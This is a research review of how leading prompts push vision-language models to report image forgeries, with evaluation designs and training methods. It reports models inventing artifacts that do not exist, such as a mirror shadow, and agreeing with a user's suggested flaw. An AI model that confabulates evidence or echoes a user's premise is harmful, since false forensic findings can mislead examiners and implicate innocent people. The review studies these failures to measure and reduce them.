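Suppose a driver sends an insurer a photograph of a dented car door. The insurer writes in a note that the driver has made false claims before and probably added the dent with editing software. The protocol below adapts the human procedures to this case and labels each step as either tested on models or only inferred from human practice.

1. **Neutral description.** A case manager removes the note, the driver's name and the file name. A fresh call contains only the photograph and a standard request to describe its surfaces, edges, shadows and reflections. The model reports a dent with a soft lower edge and blocky patches on the door. *Partly tested on models.* Lai and Huang's witness described the picture before the text arrived, but it had the question. McLaughlin and colleagues tested general descriptions, with limited gains.

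2. **Fixed record.** Software saves the description and the exact prompt, and later calls cannot change them. *Inferred from human practice.* The record may preserve errors as well as sound observations, since models often fail to correct a false statement in their own reasoning. Lyu and colleagues found that moving such a statement into the user's message made some models more likely to correct it and others less, so the way later calls present the record needs testing too.

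3. **Open question.** A new call contains the photograph, the record and the question "Is there evidence of alteration? If there is, describe it and say where. If not, answer 'nothing found'." The model lists the soft edge and the blocky patches as possible signs of editing. *Tested on models, with mixed results.* SALART-VQA offered "none of these" whenever it asked about a defect, and many models still chose one in real photographs.

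4. **Staged context.** The next call adds that the driver sent the photograph through a messaging app that compresses images. This is relevant because compression can produce blocky patches. The model withdraws its suspicion about the patches but not about the soft edge. It never receives the insurer's suspicion or the driver's history. *Partly tested on models.* The witness-arbiter study released one sentence after the description, and the benefit depended on the model. Releasing several items in order of relevance is inferred from human practice.

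5. **Logged revisions.** Software records what changed after the new information and the reason the model gave. The description of the patches stays in the record, and only their interpretation changes. If the model tries to change an observation that it rated as certain, a person who hasn't seen the new information reviews the photograph. *Inferred from human practice.* A model's confidence ratings may be a poor basis for this rule. In Lai and Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were so tightly clustered that raising the cut-off for accepting its answers from 0 to 0.85 made almost no difference to accuracy.

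6. **Authentic decoys.** The laboratory repeats the procedure on 20 authentic photographs of dented cars, with comparable background information and a separate set of calls for each. The model reports a suspicious soft edge in six of them. *Inferred from human practice as a step in casework,* although researchers routinely use authentic images to evaluate models.

The decoys limit how strongly the remaining finding can support forgery. Six reports from 20 decoys suggest a false-alarm rate of 30%. Even if the model reported a soft edge in every forged photograph, its report would multiply the odds of forgery by at most 1/0.30, or about 3.3. With only 20 decoys, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, which puts that maximum between about 1.8 and 8.4.

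Decoys in separate calls only measure the model's false-alarm rate. They can't weaken its expectation of a finding, as fillers in a human line-up can for a witness, because no call contains information about the other photographs. The 20 decoys need at least 60 extra calls, but the laboratory can reuse the results for similar cases until it changes the model or the prompts.

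## How should an evaluation measure the effect of leading prompts?

A laboratory can use decoys to measure how often a model raises false alarms under one prompt. To measure how much the wording contributes to that rate, an evaluation has to show the same model the same photographs under several wordings and change nothing else. The tests with baseball caps, missing magazines and malformed hands all changed the answer format along with the question, and the prefill experiment reported no false-alarm rates.

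### Changing one sentence

The test proposed here uses photographs, half authentic and half manipulated. The model receives each photograph in four separate calls, with a different opening sentence each time.

| Prompt | Opening sentence | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Is this photograph altered?" | Nothing about alteration |
| Conditional | "If this photograph is altered, where?" | Nothing about alteration |
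| Guilt-presuming | "Where is this photograph altered?" | That it is altered |
| Innocence-presuming | "What shows that this photograph is unaltered?" | That it is unaltered |

The same instruction follows every opening sentence. It tells the model to begin with "altered", "not altered" or "cannot tell", then list each sign of alteration and its location, or write "nothing found". The model version, image file and settings also stay the same.

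The innocence-presuming prompt measures how many forgeries a model misses when the request assumes there are none. It also helps explain why false alarms rise with the guilt-presuming prompt. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% with the neutral prompt and 30% with the guilt-presuming one. The presupposition may have caused the increase, but so may the demand for details, since a model that has to write more has more chances to mention something suspicious. The innocence-presuming prompt, "What shows that this photograph is unaltered?", also demands details. If false alarms fall with this prompt, the direction of the presupposition matters, but if they rise, the demand for details is the more likely cause.

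If a model can't answer "nothing found", it has no correct way to follow an instruction to list the artifacts in an authentic photograph. The test then can't distinguish following the required format from misreading the picture. But offering that answer also makes the leading prompts milder than the requests people usually type, as "none of these" did in SALART-VQA. A second round without the shared instruction would be closer to ordinary use, though people would have to classify the free-text replies.

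### Which photographs, and how many times?

An evaluation should measure the false-alarm rate on authentic photographs that match the manipulated ones in subject and quality. Otherwise, if most of the forgeries showed politicians, for example, a model could score well by flagging pictures of politicians. The best match for a forgery is the original photograph it was made from. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. For 20 of the edits, it also includes the original. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors and models in the study classified both versions correctly. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 accepted both pictures as real.

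The researchers also have to define "altered" and give the model that definition. For *SynCred-Bench*, a test with fabricated notices, receipts and screenshots, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 450 real images for comparison and edited some of them to look like faxes or cropped reposts. They ask the model only whether AI generated the image, so the edited images still count as real. If they asked whether the image had been altered, "altered" would be a defensible answer for those images.

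An evaluation should also run each identical prompt several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of deepfakes, tested the effect of adding a hint about where to look to a question about an artifact. With the hint, 11.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed from wrong to right and 12.0% changed from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore barely moved, although almost a quarter of the answers had changed. Some of those changes may be due to chance.

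Setting the temperature to zero, as Yu and colleagues did, removes most of this variation by making the model choose its most probable word at each step, but it also hides how much a prompt changes the probabilities. If a leading prompt raises the probability of "altered" from 45% to 55%, the verdict flips, while a rise from 5% to 45% leaves it unchanged. Ten runs at an ordinary temperature would show both changes. Ten runs on each of 200 photographs are still not equivalent to testing 2,000 photographs, because the runs on one photograph share whatever is misleading about it. Each type of prompt similarly needs several phrasings, because a phrase about "flaws" and one about "synthesis artifacts" had very different effects in the prefill experiment.

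Finally, the evaluation should also run each prompt with no image attached, because Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe images that nobody supplied. If a model mentions "overly smooth skin" in 30% of its replies both when it is given authentic portraits and when it is given no image, the portraits do not affect how often it makes that claim.

### Better detection, or more willingness to say "fake"?

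A leading prompt may increase both the hit rate H, which is the share of manipulated photographs that the model reports as altered, and the false-alarm rate F. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two possible changes. One is in sensitivity, d′, and the other is in the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

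The theory assumes that every photograph gives the model some amount of evidence for alteration, and that the model reports an alteration when this amount exceeds a threshold. For authentic photographs the amounts follow one bell curve, and for manipulated photographs they follow another of the same width, centred higher up. Sensitivity is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With the centres at −d′/2 and +d′/2, the area of each curve above the threshold is

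H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Applying z to both equations and solving for d′ and c gives the two formulas above. A positive c means that the model leans towards "not altered", and a negative c means that it leans towards "altered".

The table gives hypothetical results for a neutral prompt and two possible results for a leading one. The last column assumes that 5% of the photographs in actual use are manipulated.

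| Prompt | H | F | d′ | c | Average of H and 1 − F | Correct share of "fake" reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 | 80% | 27% |
| Leading, result A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% | 14% |
| Leading, result B | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% | 7% |

For the neutral prompt, z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.81. In result A, d′ is the same and only the threshold has moved. The model distinguishes forgeries from authentic photographs as well as before but is more likely to answer "fake". Average accuracy is also the same, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the wording had no effect. In result B, the model is worse at telling the two kinds of photograph apart.

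Even the pure shift in result A makes the model's reports much less reliable when forgeries are rare. Of 1,000 photographs, 50 are manipulated and 950 are authentic. With the neutral prompt, the model catches 35 forgeries and wrongly reports 95 authentic photographs, so 35 of its 130 reports are correct. With the leading prompt, it catches 45 forgeries and wrongly reports 285 authentic photographs, so 45 of its 330 reports are correct. The leading prompt therefore adds 10 detected forgeries and 190 false accusations.

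The same shift would be sensible if most of the photographs were forged. If four out of five were, the leading prompt would lower the model's total error rate from 26% to 14%. A user who asks only about suspicious pictures might therefore want a lower threshold for calling a picture forged. But it would be better to set that threshold openly, using a known base rate, than to let it depend on how the question is phrased.

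With 200 photographs of each kind, the 95% margin of error for each d′ in the table is about 0.3. A fall from 1.81 to 1.03 would be clear, but a fall of 0.2 could be chance. The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a report to each count and one photograph to each total. A model with no false alarms in 200 photographs would then have a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%.

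The assumption of equal widths is a bigger problem, because manipulated photographs probably vary more than authentic ones, from obvious forgeries to invisible ones. If the evidence varied one and a half times as much among forgeries as among authentic photographs, lowering the threshold until false alarms rose from 10% to 30% would raise hits from 70% to only 85%. The measured d′ would drop from 1.81 to 1.55, even though the model was no worse at detecting forgeries. Asking for a confidence rating with every verdict helps, because it lets researchers compare hits and false alarms at several thresholds.

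### What current benchmarks ask

Yang and colleagues begin their prompt with "You are an AI-generated image detector." The prompt then asks whether AI generated the image and requires a true-or-false verdict, a confidence and two to four sentences of visual evidence. The question presupposes nothing about the image, but the assigned role might suggest that there is something to detect. The model also can't answer "cannot tell".

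Yu and colleagues assign no role to the general-purpose models. They ask whether the image is a real photograph or contains AI-generated content, and tell the models to explain the visible evidence "without inventing artifacts". They also allow a shorter explanation when there is little evidence. But another instruction encourages the models to suspect AI-generated content: "Do not treat the absence of obvious artifacts as proof of authenticity." The models have to choose a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive.

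The table applies the two formulas to some of the published results. Hits and false alarms are percentages.

| Model | Test | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SynCred-Bench | 69.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SynCred-Bench | 12.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | +1.9 |
| GLM-5V Turbo | SynCred-Bench | 59.7 | 39.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | WildAIGC-Bench | 60.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | +0.9 |
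| GPT-5.6 Sol | WildAIGC-Bench | 40.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | +1.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | WildAIGC-Bench | 61.5 | 16.6 | 1.3 | +0.3 |

GLM-5V Turbo caught almost five times as many fabricated images as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it was much worse at telling them from real ones. Gemini mostly just required more evidence before it said "AI-generated". (Its d′ is uncertain, because it rests on two false alarms.)

Of the 15 models given the detector role, 14 still leaned towards "real", so the role did not make most of them over-report fakes. It may still have moved their thresholds, but every version of the prompt included it. Comparing the two benchmarks can't settle this, because they use different models and very different images. It is also unknown whether the warning against inventing artifacts works, since neither study counted invented artifacts. The role and the warning could both be added to the crossed design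 as factors, with each photograph tested with and without each of them.

### Checking each claim

A model can reach the correct verdict and still invent evidence for it, so an evaluation also has to check every artifact the model names. In the hypothetical example below, researchers have added a dent to a photograph of a car door and know which pixels they changed. The model calls the photograph altered in nine of ten runs and gives these reasons.

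| Claim | Does the feature exist? | Is it where the reply says? | "Altered" verdicts after covering that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dent has an unnaturally soft lower edge | Yes | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| The mirror's shadow points the wrong way | No, the mirror casts no shadow | No | 9 of 10 |
| There are blocky patches in the sky | Yes, from compression | Yes | 9 of 10 |

Only the first claim gives sound evidence that the model used to reach its verdict. The model confabulated the second. The third describes a real feature but misinterprets it, and the model would have reached the same verdict without it.

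Covering part of a picture can itself look like tampering, so researchers should also cover an area of the same size elsewhere and compare the results. *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar test into the training of a detector, which learns to mark the areas its verdict depends on.

Yu and colleagues ran something close to this test when they cropped social media posts to leave only the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train and cited the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When the crop removed the watermark, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage, so the watermark probably caused the first verdict. In 12 posts, cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the supposed event, and the average hit rate of the eight general-purpose models fell by 45 points. In 35 posts where the researchers found neither in the removed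 margin, the hit rate rose by one point. Cropping also changes the apparent size of the picture, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

A model's explanation of its verdict is weaker evidence. When the models in SynCred-Bench mistook fabricated images for real ones, 66% of their explanations cited the image's structured layout. Yang and colleagues caution that such explanations don't directly show what caused the verdict.

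### Counting unsupported artifacts

TriDF measures whether the artifacts in an explanation exist. At least three people compared each deepfake with its authentic counterpart and marked the types of artifact they saw, such as blurring or distorted anatomy, and the majority decided. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then read each explanation and listed the types it mentioned. If R is the set of types in the explanation and Y is the set that people marked, the two main scores are

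Cover = |R ∩ Y| / |Y|

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ Y| / |R|

Cover is the share of the artifact types marked by people that an explanation mentions, and CHAIR is the share of the artifact types in the explanation that nobody marked. If people marked four types and the explanation mentions five, including three of those four, its Cover is 75% and its CHAIR is 40%.

One version of the prompt tells the model, truthfully, that the sample is a deepfake and asks for all noticeable artifacts. The other asks for a verdict first and then the artifacts. These are the results for images, as percentages.

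| Model | Cover, told it is fake | CHAIR, told it is fake | Cover, not told | CHAIR, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 65.1 | 27.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 54.3 | 42.1 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 39.9 | 72.4 |

When correctly told that the images were fake, these models found more of the real artifacts, but more than half of the artifacts they named were still unsupported. CHAIR, which measures invention, was lower with this leading prompt, but the comparison can't show whether the prompt made models invent more or less. Jiang-Lin and colleagues set CHAIR to 100% whenever a model calls a fake image real, which can happen only when the model hasn't been told that the image is fake.

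An explanation that names no artifacts also gets a CHAIR of 100%, as a penalty for not answering, which is a more serious problem for measuring false evidence. MiniCPM-V 2.6 has a Cover of zero and a CHAIR of 100% in every condition, which could mean that it invented everything or that it named nothing. The published formulas are for deepfakes, and applying them literally to an authentic photograph would give the correct reply, "nothing found", the worst possible score. The benchmark includes a prompt stating that the sample is fake, but only for deepfakes, so it doesn't show what happens when that statement is false.

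Jiang-Lin and colleagues also report the share of explanations with at least one unsupported artifact. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was over 99% with both prompts. Its explanations were about twice as long as those of other models, and a longer list is more likely to contain at least one error. For authentic photographs, the average number of invented artifacts per reply and the share of replies with none would be more informative.

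### When one model grades another

In TriDF, people decide which artifacts exist, and the grading model only has to recognise them in a text. *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepfakeJudge, a grading model with a harder task. It looks at the image and rates an explanation from 1 to 5, with no human explanation to compare it with.

Annotators marked artifacts in fake images, and GPT-4o-mini turned their notes into explanations that were given a score of 5. A model then wrote four progressively worse versions of each. The researchers trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL on these ratings. The larger one picked the better of two explanations 96.2% of the time on generated examples and 98.9% of the time on a set rated by people. The smaller one graded explanations from other models, and the average scores were 3.59 for Qwen3-VL-235B,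 3.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.32 for SIDA, a specialised detector.

The 98.9% figure is less impressive than it looks. Two people rated 100 pairs, and Kuckreja and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two raters agreed, which removed the hardest cases. Qwen3-VL-235B, with no special training as a judge, scored 99.4% on the same set.

DeepfakeJudge may also be grading the verdict more than the evidence. It receives the image's true label, and many of the worst explanations in its training data reach the wrong verdict, so it could often pick the better explanation by checking which one matches the label. If the label says a photograph is authentic, for example, the judge can mark any claim of tampering as wrong without using the image. Kuckreja and colleagues point out that the ratings rise with detection accuracy, but a judge that rewards correct verdicts would be expected to produce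 the same pattern.

The rating scale also allows some invented evidence. The instructions for writing an explanation worth 4 out of 5 permit a random wrong artifact alongside mostly correct ones. In a court report, that one artifact could be the finding that matters. It would be useful to give the evaluation's judge correct verdicts with invented evidence and wrong verdicts with accurate observations, and see which it rates higher.

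Human grading still leaves some doubt. For *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) had five annotators describe the signs of manipulation in the same ten images. The annotators' agreement was only 0.5 on what had been manipulated and 0.44 on the visual evidence, on scales where 1 is presumably full agreement. An artifact that one annotator missed may therefore be real. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by editing the images themselves, because comparing the original and edited files shows which pixels changed. People still have to judge whether the change left a visible trace.

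## Can training teach models to reject false premises without missing real evidence?

A fair test of training needs questions with true premises as well as false ones, because a model that rejects every premise is useless to an examiner. CP-Bench has both kinds, and Khayatan and colleagues used it along with their own HalluScope to test HalluVL-DPO, a method for retraining existing models.

### Pairing a grounded answer with an invented one

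HalluVL-DPO is a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), so it needs pairs of better and worse answers. Khayatan and colleagues produced the pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini turned about 30,000 captions into prompts for an image generator and listed objects that each picture should not contain. An object detector then checked the generated pictures, and about 27,500 passed.
2. Each picture received several kinds of request. Some asked for a detail of an absent object, such as the colour of a bus that isn't there, and others for a detail of a visible one. The rest asked whether an object was present or requested a description.
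3. The model that was about to be retrained wrote most of the answers itself, with hints to steer it. A correct hint led it to answer that there was no bus, and a false hint led it to invent a white one. When the bus was really there, a false hint led it to deny the bus, so that the pair taught it to accept a true premise.
4. GPT-5-mini scored how much the two answers differed. Near-paraphrases scored 1, answers with the same objects but different details scored 2, and pairs in which only one answer mentioned an object scored 3. Dividing by the average score for that kind of request gave the pair's weight.

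Training then minimises

L = −E[ w · log σ( β(r₊ − r₋) ) ], where

r₊ = log [ π_θ(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ] and r₋ = log [ π_θ(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) ].

Here x is the picture and the request, y₊ is the better answer, y₋ is the worse one and w is the pair's weight. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. So r₊ and r₋ measure how much training has raised or lowered the log probability of each answer. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β (0.1 in these experiments) controls how much a given change counts, and E is the average over all pairs.

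At the start, the two models are identical, so r₊ and r₋ are zero and a pair with a weight of 1 has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the better answer ten times as probable and the worse one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49. Doubling a pair's weight doubles its influence.

### What Qwen2-VL-7B gained and lost

The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B as percentages. SENTINEL is an earlier DPO method that targets invented objects in general.

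| Version | False premises rejected (HalluScope) | False premises rejected (CP-Bench) | True premises accepted (CP-Bench) | Visible objects recognised (HalluScope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 19.2 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| SENTINEL | 57.6 | 16.9 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| HalluVL-DPO, equal weights | 80.4 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 93.4 |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 82.8 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 92.0 |

SENTINEL had almost no effect on how often models accepted false premises. In the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the share of descriptions that contained an invented object from 53% to 9%, but the model still accepted about 95% of HalluScope's false premises. A model can evidently learn to describe pictures more accurately without learning to reject false premises in questions.

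HalluVL-DPO taught Qwen2-VL-7B to reject false premises, but the retrained model accepted only 70% of true ones, down from 88%. Some of this drop may reflect caution, because the grader counted "I can't tell" as a failure to accept the premise. The model's recognition of visible objects barely changed, so a test with only yes-or-no questions would have missed most of the drop.

The model became much better at telling true premises from false ones, and also less willing to accept either. If accepting a true premise counts as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm, its sensitivity, d′, rose from 0.3 to 1.2, and its criterion, c, moved from −1.0 to about 0.1.

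Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often premises are true. By the CP-Bench figures, the retrained model handles more questions correctly than the original only if fewer than about three quarters of them have true premises. In everyday use, most premises are probably true, since people tend to ask about the colour of a bus when they can see one. With 90% true premises, the original model would be right 81% of the time and the retrained one 70%.

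Khayatan and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work, reporting an object that isn't there does more harm than hesitating over one that is. This is less obvious in forensics, where missing a forgery can also lead to an innocent person's conviction, for example if somebody has edited a photograph to place them at the scene.

The choice of training pairs affects the size of the cost. In an experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Khayatan and colleagues trained on 9,000 pairs at a time:

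| Training pairs | False premises rejected | Visible objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 94.9% |
| Score 2 only | 64.0% | 88.4% |
| Score 3 only | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| Half score 2, half score 3 | 79.5% | 80.8% |

The researchers attribute the drop in recognition to the score 3 pairs, where the better answer was more often a denial. The mixture kept nearly all of the gain with a smaller drop. But balancing the questions doesn't fully prevent the drop. The main training set had equal numbers of questions about absent and visible objects, and Qwen2-VL-7B still lost 18 points on true premises.

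Training can also teach a model to say less. When Qwen2-VL-7B wrote two descriptions of each picture, with a hint for only one of them, the better descriptions were about half as long as the worse ones. A model trained only on those pairs wrote descriptions more than 70% shorter than before. They contained fewer invented details, but a forensic report shortened this much would also leave out real observations. Giving hints for both descriptions made the better and worse ones nearly equal in length.

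Qwen3-VL, a newer model trained without HalluVL-DPO, scores nearly as well on HalluScope as the retrained model, so ordinary improvements in training may achieve as much. It is unclear whether Qwen3-VL also rejects more true premises, because Khayatan and colleagues don't report a CP-Bench result for it.

When the researchers left out one kind of training pair, performance fell mainly on tests with similar questions. Teaching a model to say that a bus is absent from a photograph may therefore do little to help it when it is asked where a photograph was altered.

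### Training a habit of looking for counterevidence

A more general habit, such as looking for evidence against one's own guesses, might carry over better. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to teach language models this habit in *Failing to Falsify*. They adapted a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers, and then tested only triples that fitted their guess.

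In each of up to 45 rounds of the new version, a model states its guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple follows the rule. All 11 models and settings mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The researchers then tried two instructions developed for people. One was to take a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement, so that a triple that breaks the hidden rule is an example of the second rule.

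The main result, a rise in rule discovery from 42% to 56%, is an average across the six models tested in reasoning mode, with the results for the two instructions combined. The five models tested without reasoning discovered an average of 19% of the rules with no added instruction, 25% when told to think in opposites and 13% when told to look for two rules. The instructions therefore seem to require a model that can reason about them.

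To make the habit permanent, Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B play the game with the instruction to think in opposites. They then trained each model to produce the same proposals and reasoning without the instruction. The training used 72,000 turns, including turns from lost games. It raised success on new rules to about the level achieved with the instruction.

Some of the benefit transferred to other tasks. When asked to work out which objects switch on a machine, the trained models did better than the originals, but not as well as models that received the instruction directly. In another task, the researchers told a model that its answer to a competition mathematics problem was wrong and let it try again up to five times. After training, the share of problems that Qwen3-8B eventually solved rose from 33% to 60% on one test and from 30% to 40% on a harder one. The gains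 for Qwen3-32B were small and not statistically significant.

None of these tasks involved images, and all of them gave the model truthful feedback. The machine either switched on or didn't, and in the mathematics task the feedback showed that the model's answer was wrong. Examining a photograph provides no such feedback. A model that flags a dent as possibly pasted in could still look for counterevidence, such as by checking whether the image noise is the same on both sides of the edge. But it would have to interpret the result with the same visual processing that led it to flag the dent.

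### Recording evidence before the verdict

Forensic detectors that explain their verdicts learn from example explanations. If an annotator, human or machine, knows that an image is fake and has to explain why, the annotator is in the same position as a model prompted with "This is a fake; list the artifacts". The detector then learns to imitate explanations that may include invented evidence.

In *REVEAL*, Cao, Mei and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by collecting evidence first. Eight existing forensic programs examined each image for signs such as unusual pixel noise, odd frequency patterns and inconsistent shadows. A large multimodal model then combined their output into a chain of reasoning that ended in a verdict. The dataset had 30,000 authentic and 30,000 generated images, with 29,000 of each used for training. In the published examples, the explanation of an authentic image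 describes several views of it and reports nothing abnormal. LEGION was trained only on fakes, so it had no examples of that kind.

The detector learns to write in the same order. If x is the image, z the written evidence and y the verdict, the training follows

p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

so the evidence comes first and the verdict depends on both the evidence and the image. A detector that gives its verdict first follows p(y | x) · p(z | x, y) instead. Cao and colleagues argue that their order makes the explanation a genuine cause of the verdict. But by the rules of probability the two products are equal, so any combination of verdicts and explanations that one order can produce, the other can too. Writing the evidence first gives it a chance to influence the verdict, but the model can still decide from the image and write evidence to suit.

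Training with the evidence before the verdict may help somewhat. It gave an accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 82.4% when the verdict came first. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, reportedly raised this to 95.3%. But elsewhere the paper attributes the 85.7% to Qwen2.5-VL-7B before reinforcement learning and the 95.3% to a different model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, after it, so the difference between them doesn't measure one model's improvement. Qwen's score rose by 6.5 points after reinforcement learning, and LLaVA's by about 2.

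The evidence is also unreliable. The best of the eight programs was right only 65.5% of the time, and a majority vote of all eight was right 78.4% of the time. Cao and colleagues don't state whether the model that wrote the explanations knew the correct verdict. In reinforcement learning, a correct verdict has a weight of 0.8 and agreement with the filtered views of the image only 0.1, so a right answer with poor evidence still earns most of the reward. The paper also reports no separate accuracy for authentic images. If half of the test images were authentic, as in the training set, an overall accuracy of 95.3% would allow a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

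### Training perception before reasoning

In *Seeing Before Reasoning*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025) attribute models' poor explanations to poor visual perception. They train their detector, Forensic-Chat, in two stages. First, they train only the vision encoder, using 25,000 photographs and a copy of each that software has compressed and reconstructed. Each copy shows the same scene but contains faint traces of the software, so the subject of the picture doesn't help distinguish the copy from the original. They then freeze the encoder and train the language model on conversations about 34,000 images, half of them authentic. These conversations compare what is visible with what common sense predicts, such as how a hand normally looks.

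Forensic-Chat's accuracy averaged 90.3% after the first training stage alone, 93.3% after the second alone and 98.3% after both. But four of the seven test sets in this average contain only fakes, so a program that called everything fake would score about 79%. The GenImage results are more informative because half of the pictures are real. Forensic-Chat's accuracy there averaged 97.6%, which means it mistook at most about 5% of the real pictures for fakes. On two collections of images from social media, accuracy was only 81% and 82%. After the first stage alone it was about 60% on both, probably because compression had destroyed the faint traces.

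In one published conversation, a user gives something close to a leading prompt by suggesting that something is wrong with a woman's ankle in an AI-generated picture. The model, Forensic-Chat, agrees, then describes a flaw in the heel of her shoe. Lin and colleagues present the conversation as an example of a helpful explanation, and the flaw may be real. Making the same suggestion about an authentic photograph would have shown whether the model was examining the ankle or just agreeing with the user.

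### Tying the explanation to the verdict

EviDet, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, separates classifying an image from explaining the verdict. One network receives only the image and classifies it as real, fully generated or partly edited. It also divides the image into 1,024 patches and scores each on how strongly it supports a verdict of "fake". A language model then writes the explanation from the verdict, the scores and the network's visual features. Since the classifying network never receives the user's words, a leading prompt can't change the verdict. The prompt could still influence the explanation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

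During training, the network has to show that the high-scoring patches matter. For fakes that it already recognises, it minimises (leaving out the weights of the two terms)

−log P_keep + max(0, m − (P − P_drop)).

P is the probability of "fake" for the whole image, P_keep is the probability when mainly the high-scoring patches remain, and P_drop is the probability when those patches are suppressed. The margin m was between 0.10 and 0.15. If suppressing the patches lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, training penalizes the network because the patches made little difference. A fall to 0.50 would bring no penalty. For authentic images, a different term pushes all the scores towards zero, so the network learns to mark nothing.

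In the main test, EviDet wrongly flagged 1.2% of authentic images and correctly classified 100% of generated images and 99.5% of edited ones. These images came from the same collection as the training data. On 12,000 images from another source, half of them made by an unfamiliar type of generator, its accuracy fell to 82.9%. The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the authentic and generated images in that test.

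The explanations improved less than the verdicts. When EviDet writes about an image it has judged fake, it compares the probability of each possible next word with and without the patch scores and favours words that the scores make more likely. For a word t, the score is

s(t) = log p_with(t) + α [ log p_with(t) − log p_without(t) ],

with α set to 1. Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.3 either way, while "edge" has a probability of 0.2 with the patch scores and 0.05 without them. "Lighting" scores −1.20 and "edge" scores −0.22, so the model writes "edge", although "lighting" was the more probable word. The method thus discourages stock phrases that would suit any image.

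On TriDF, this method lowered the share of unsupported artifact types, those the model named but no annotator had marked, from 73% to 54%. The share of marked artifacts that the explanations mentioned rose from 25% to 39%, so the model wasn't just naming fewer artifacts. But 84% of explanations still contained at least one unsupported artifact. And if the network wrongly calls an authentic photograph fake, the method will favour words about whatever caused the error, so the explanation would be false evidence even though it is faithful to the verdict.

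### Data that would target the problem directly

HalluVL-DPO trains on leading questions but not on forgeries. The forensic detectors train on both authentic and fake images, but their reported tests don't include a false-alarm rate for leading requests. The obvious next step is to combine the two approaches by training on authentic photographs and edited copies of them, using the same leading prompts for both. The table shows possible pairs of answers for a photograph of a car door and a copy edited to add a dent.

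| Photograph | Request | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Where is this photograph altered?" | "I find no sign of alteration." | "The door has an unnaturally smooth edge." |
| Dent added | "Where is this photograph altered?" | "The dent's lower edge is too soft." | "I find no sign of alteration." |
| Dent added | "Where is this photograph altered?" | "The dent's lower edge is too soft." | "The mirror's shadow points the wrong way." |
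| Dent added | "What shows that this photograph is unaltered?" | "It looks altered, because the dent's lower edge is too soft." | "The lighting is consistent throughout." |

The pair for the original teaches the model to reject a false premise, and the next pair teaches it to accept a true one. With only one of these pairs, training would reward a model for always denying alterations or always finding them. The mirror example covers a correct verdict with invented evidence, much like the HalluVL-DPO pairs that change only a detail of a visible object. When the researchers removed those pairs, performance fell on every benchmark. The worse answer in each pair would be easy to collect, because leading prompts already produce such answers.

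When an edit leaves no visible trace, the better answer should be "I can't tell", even though the researchers know what was changed. If the better answer named the dent in such a photograph, the model would learn to guess. The researchers would also have to test the trained model on new kinds of edits and new wordings, since HalluVL-DPO's gains depended so much on how similar the training and test questions were.

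It is unclear whether anyone has trained a forensic model on this full combination. HalluVL-DPO's results suggest that such training would reduce false alarms under leading prompts but might also make the model miss some real alterations.
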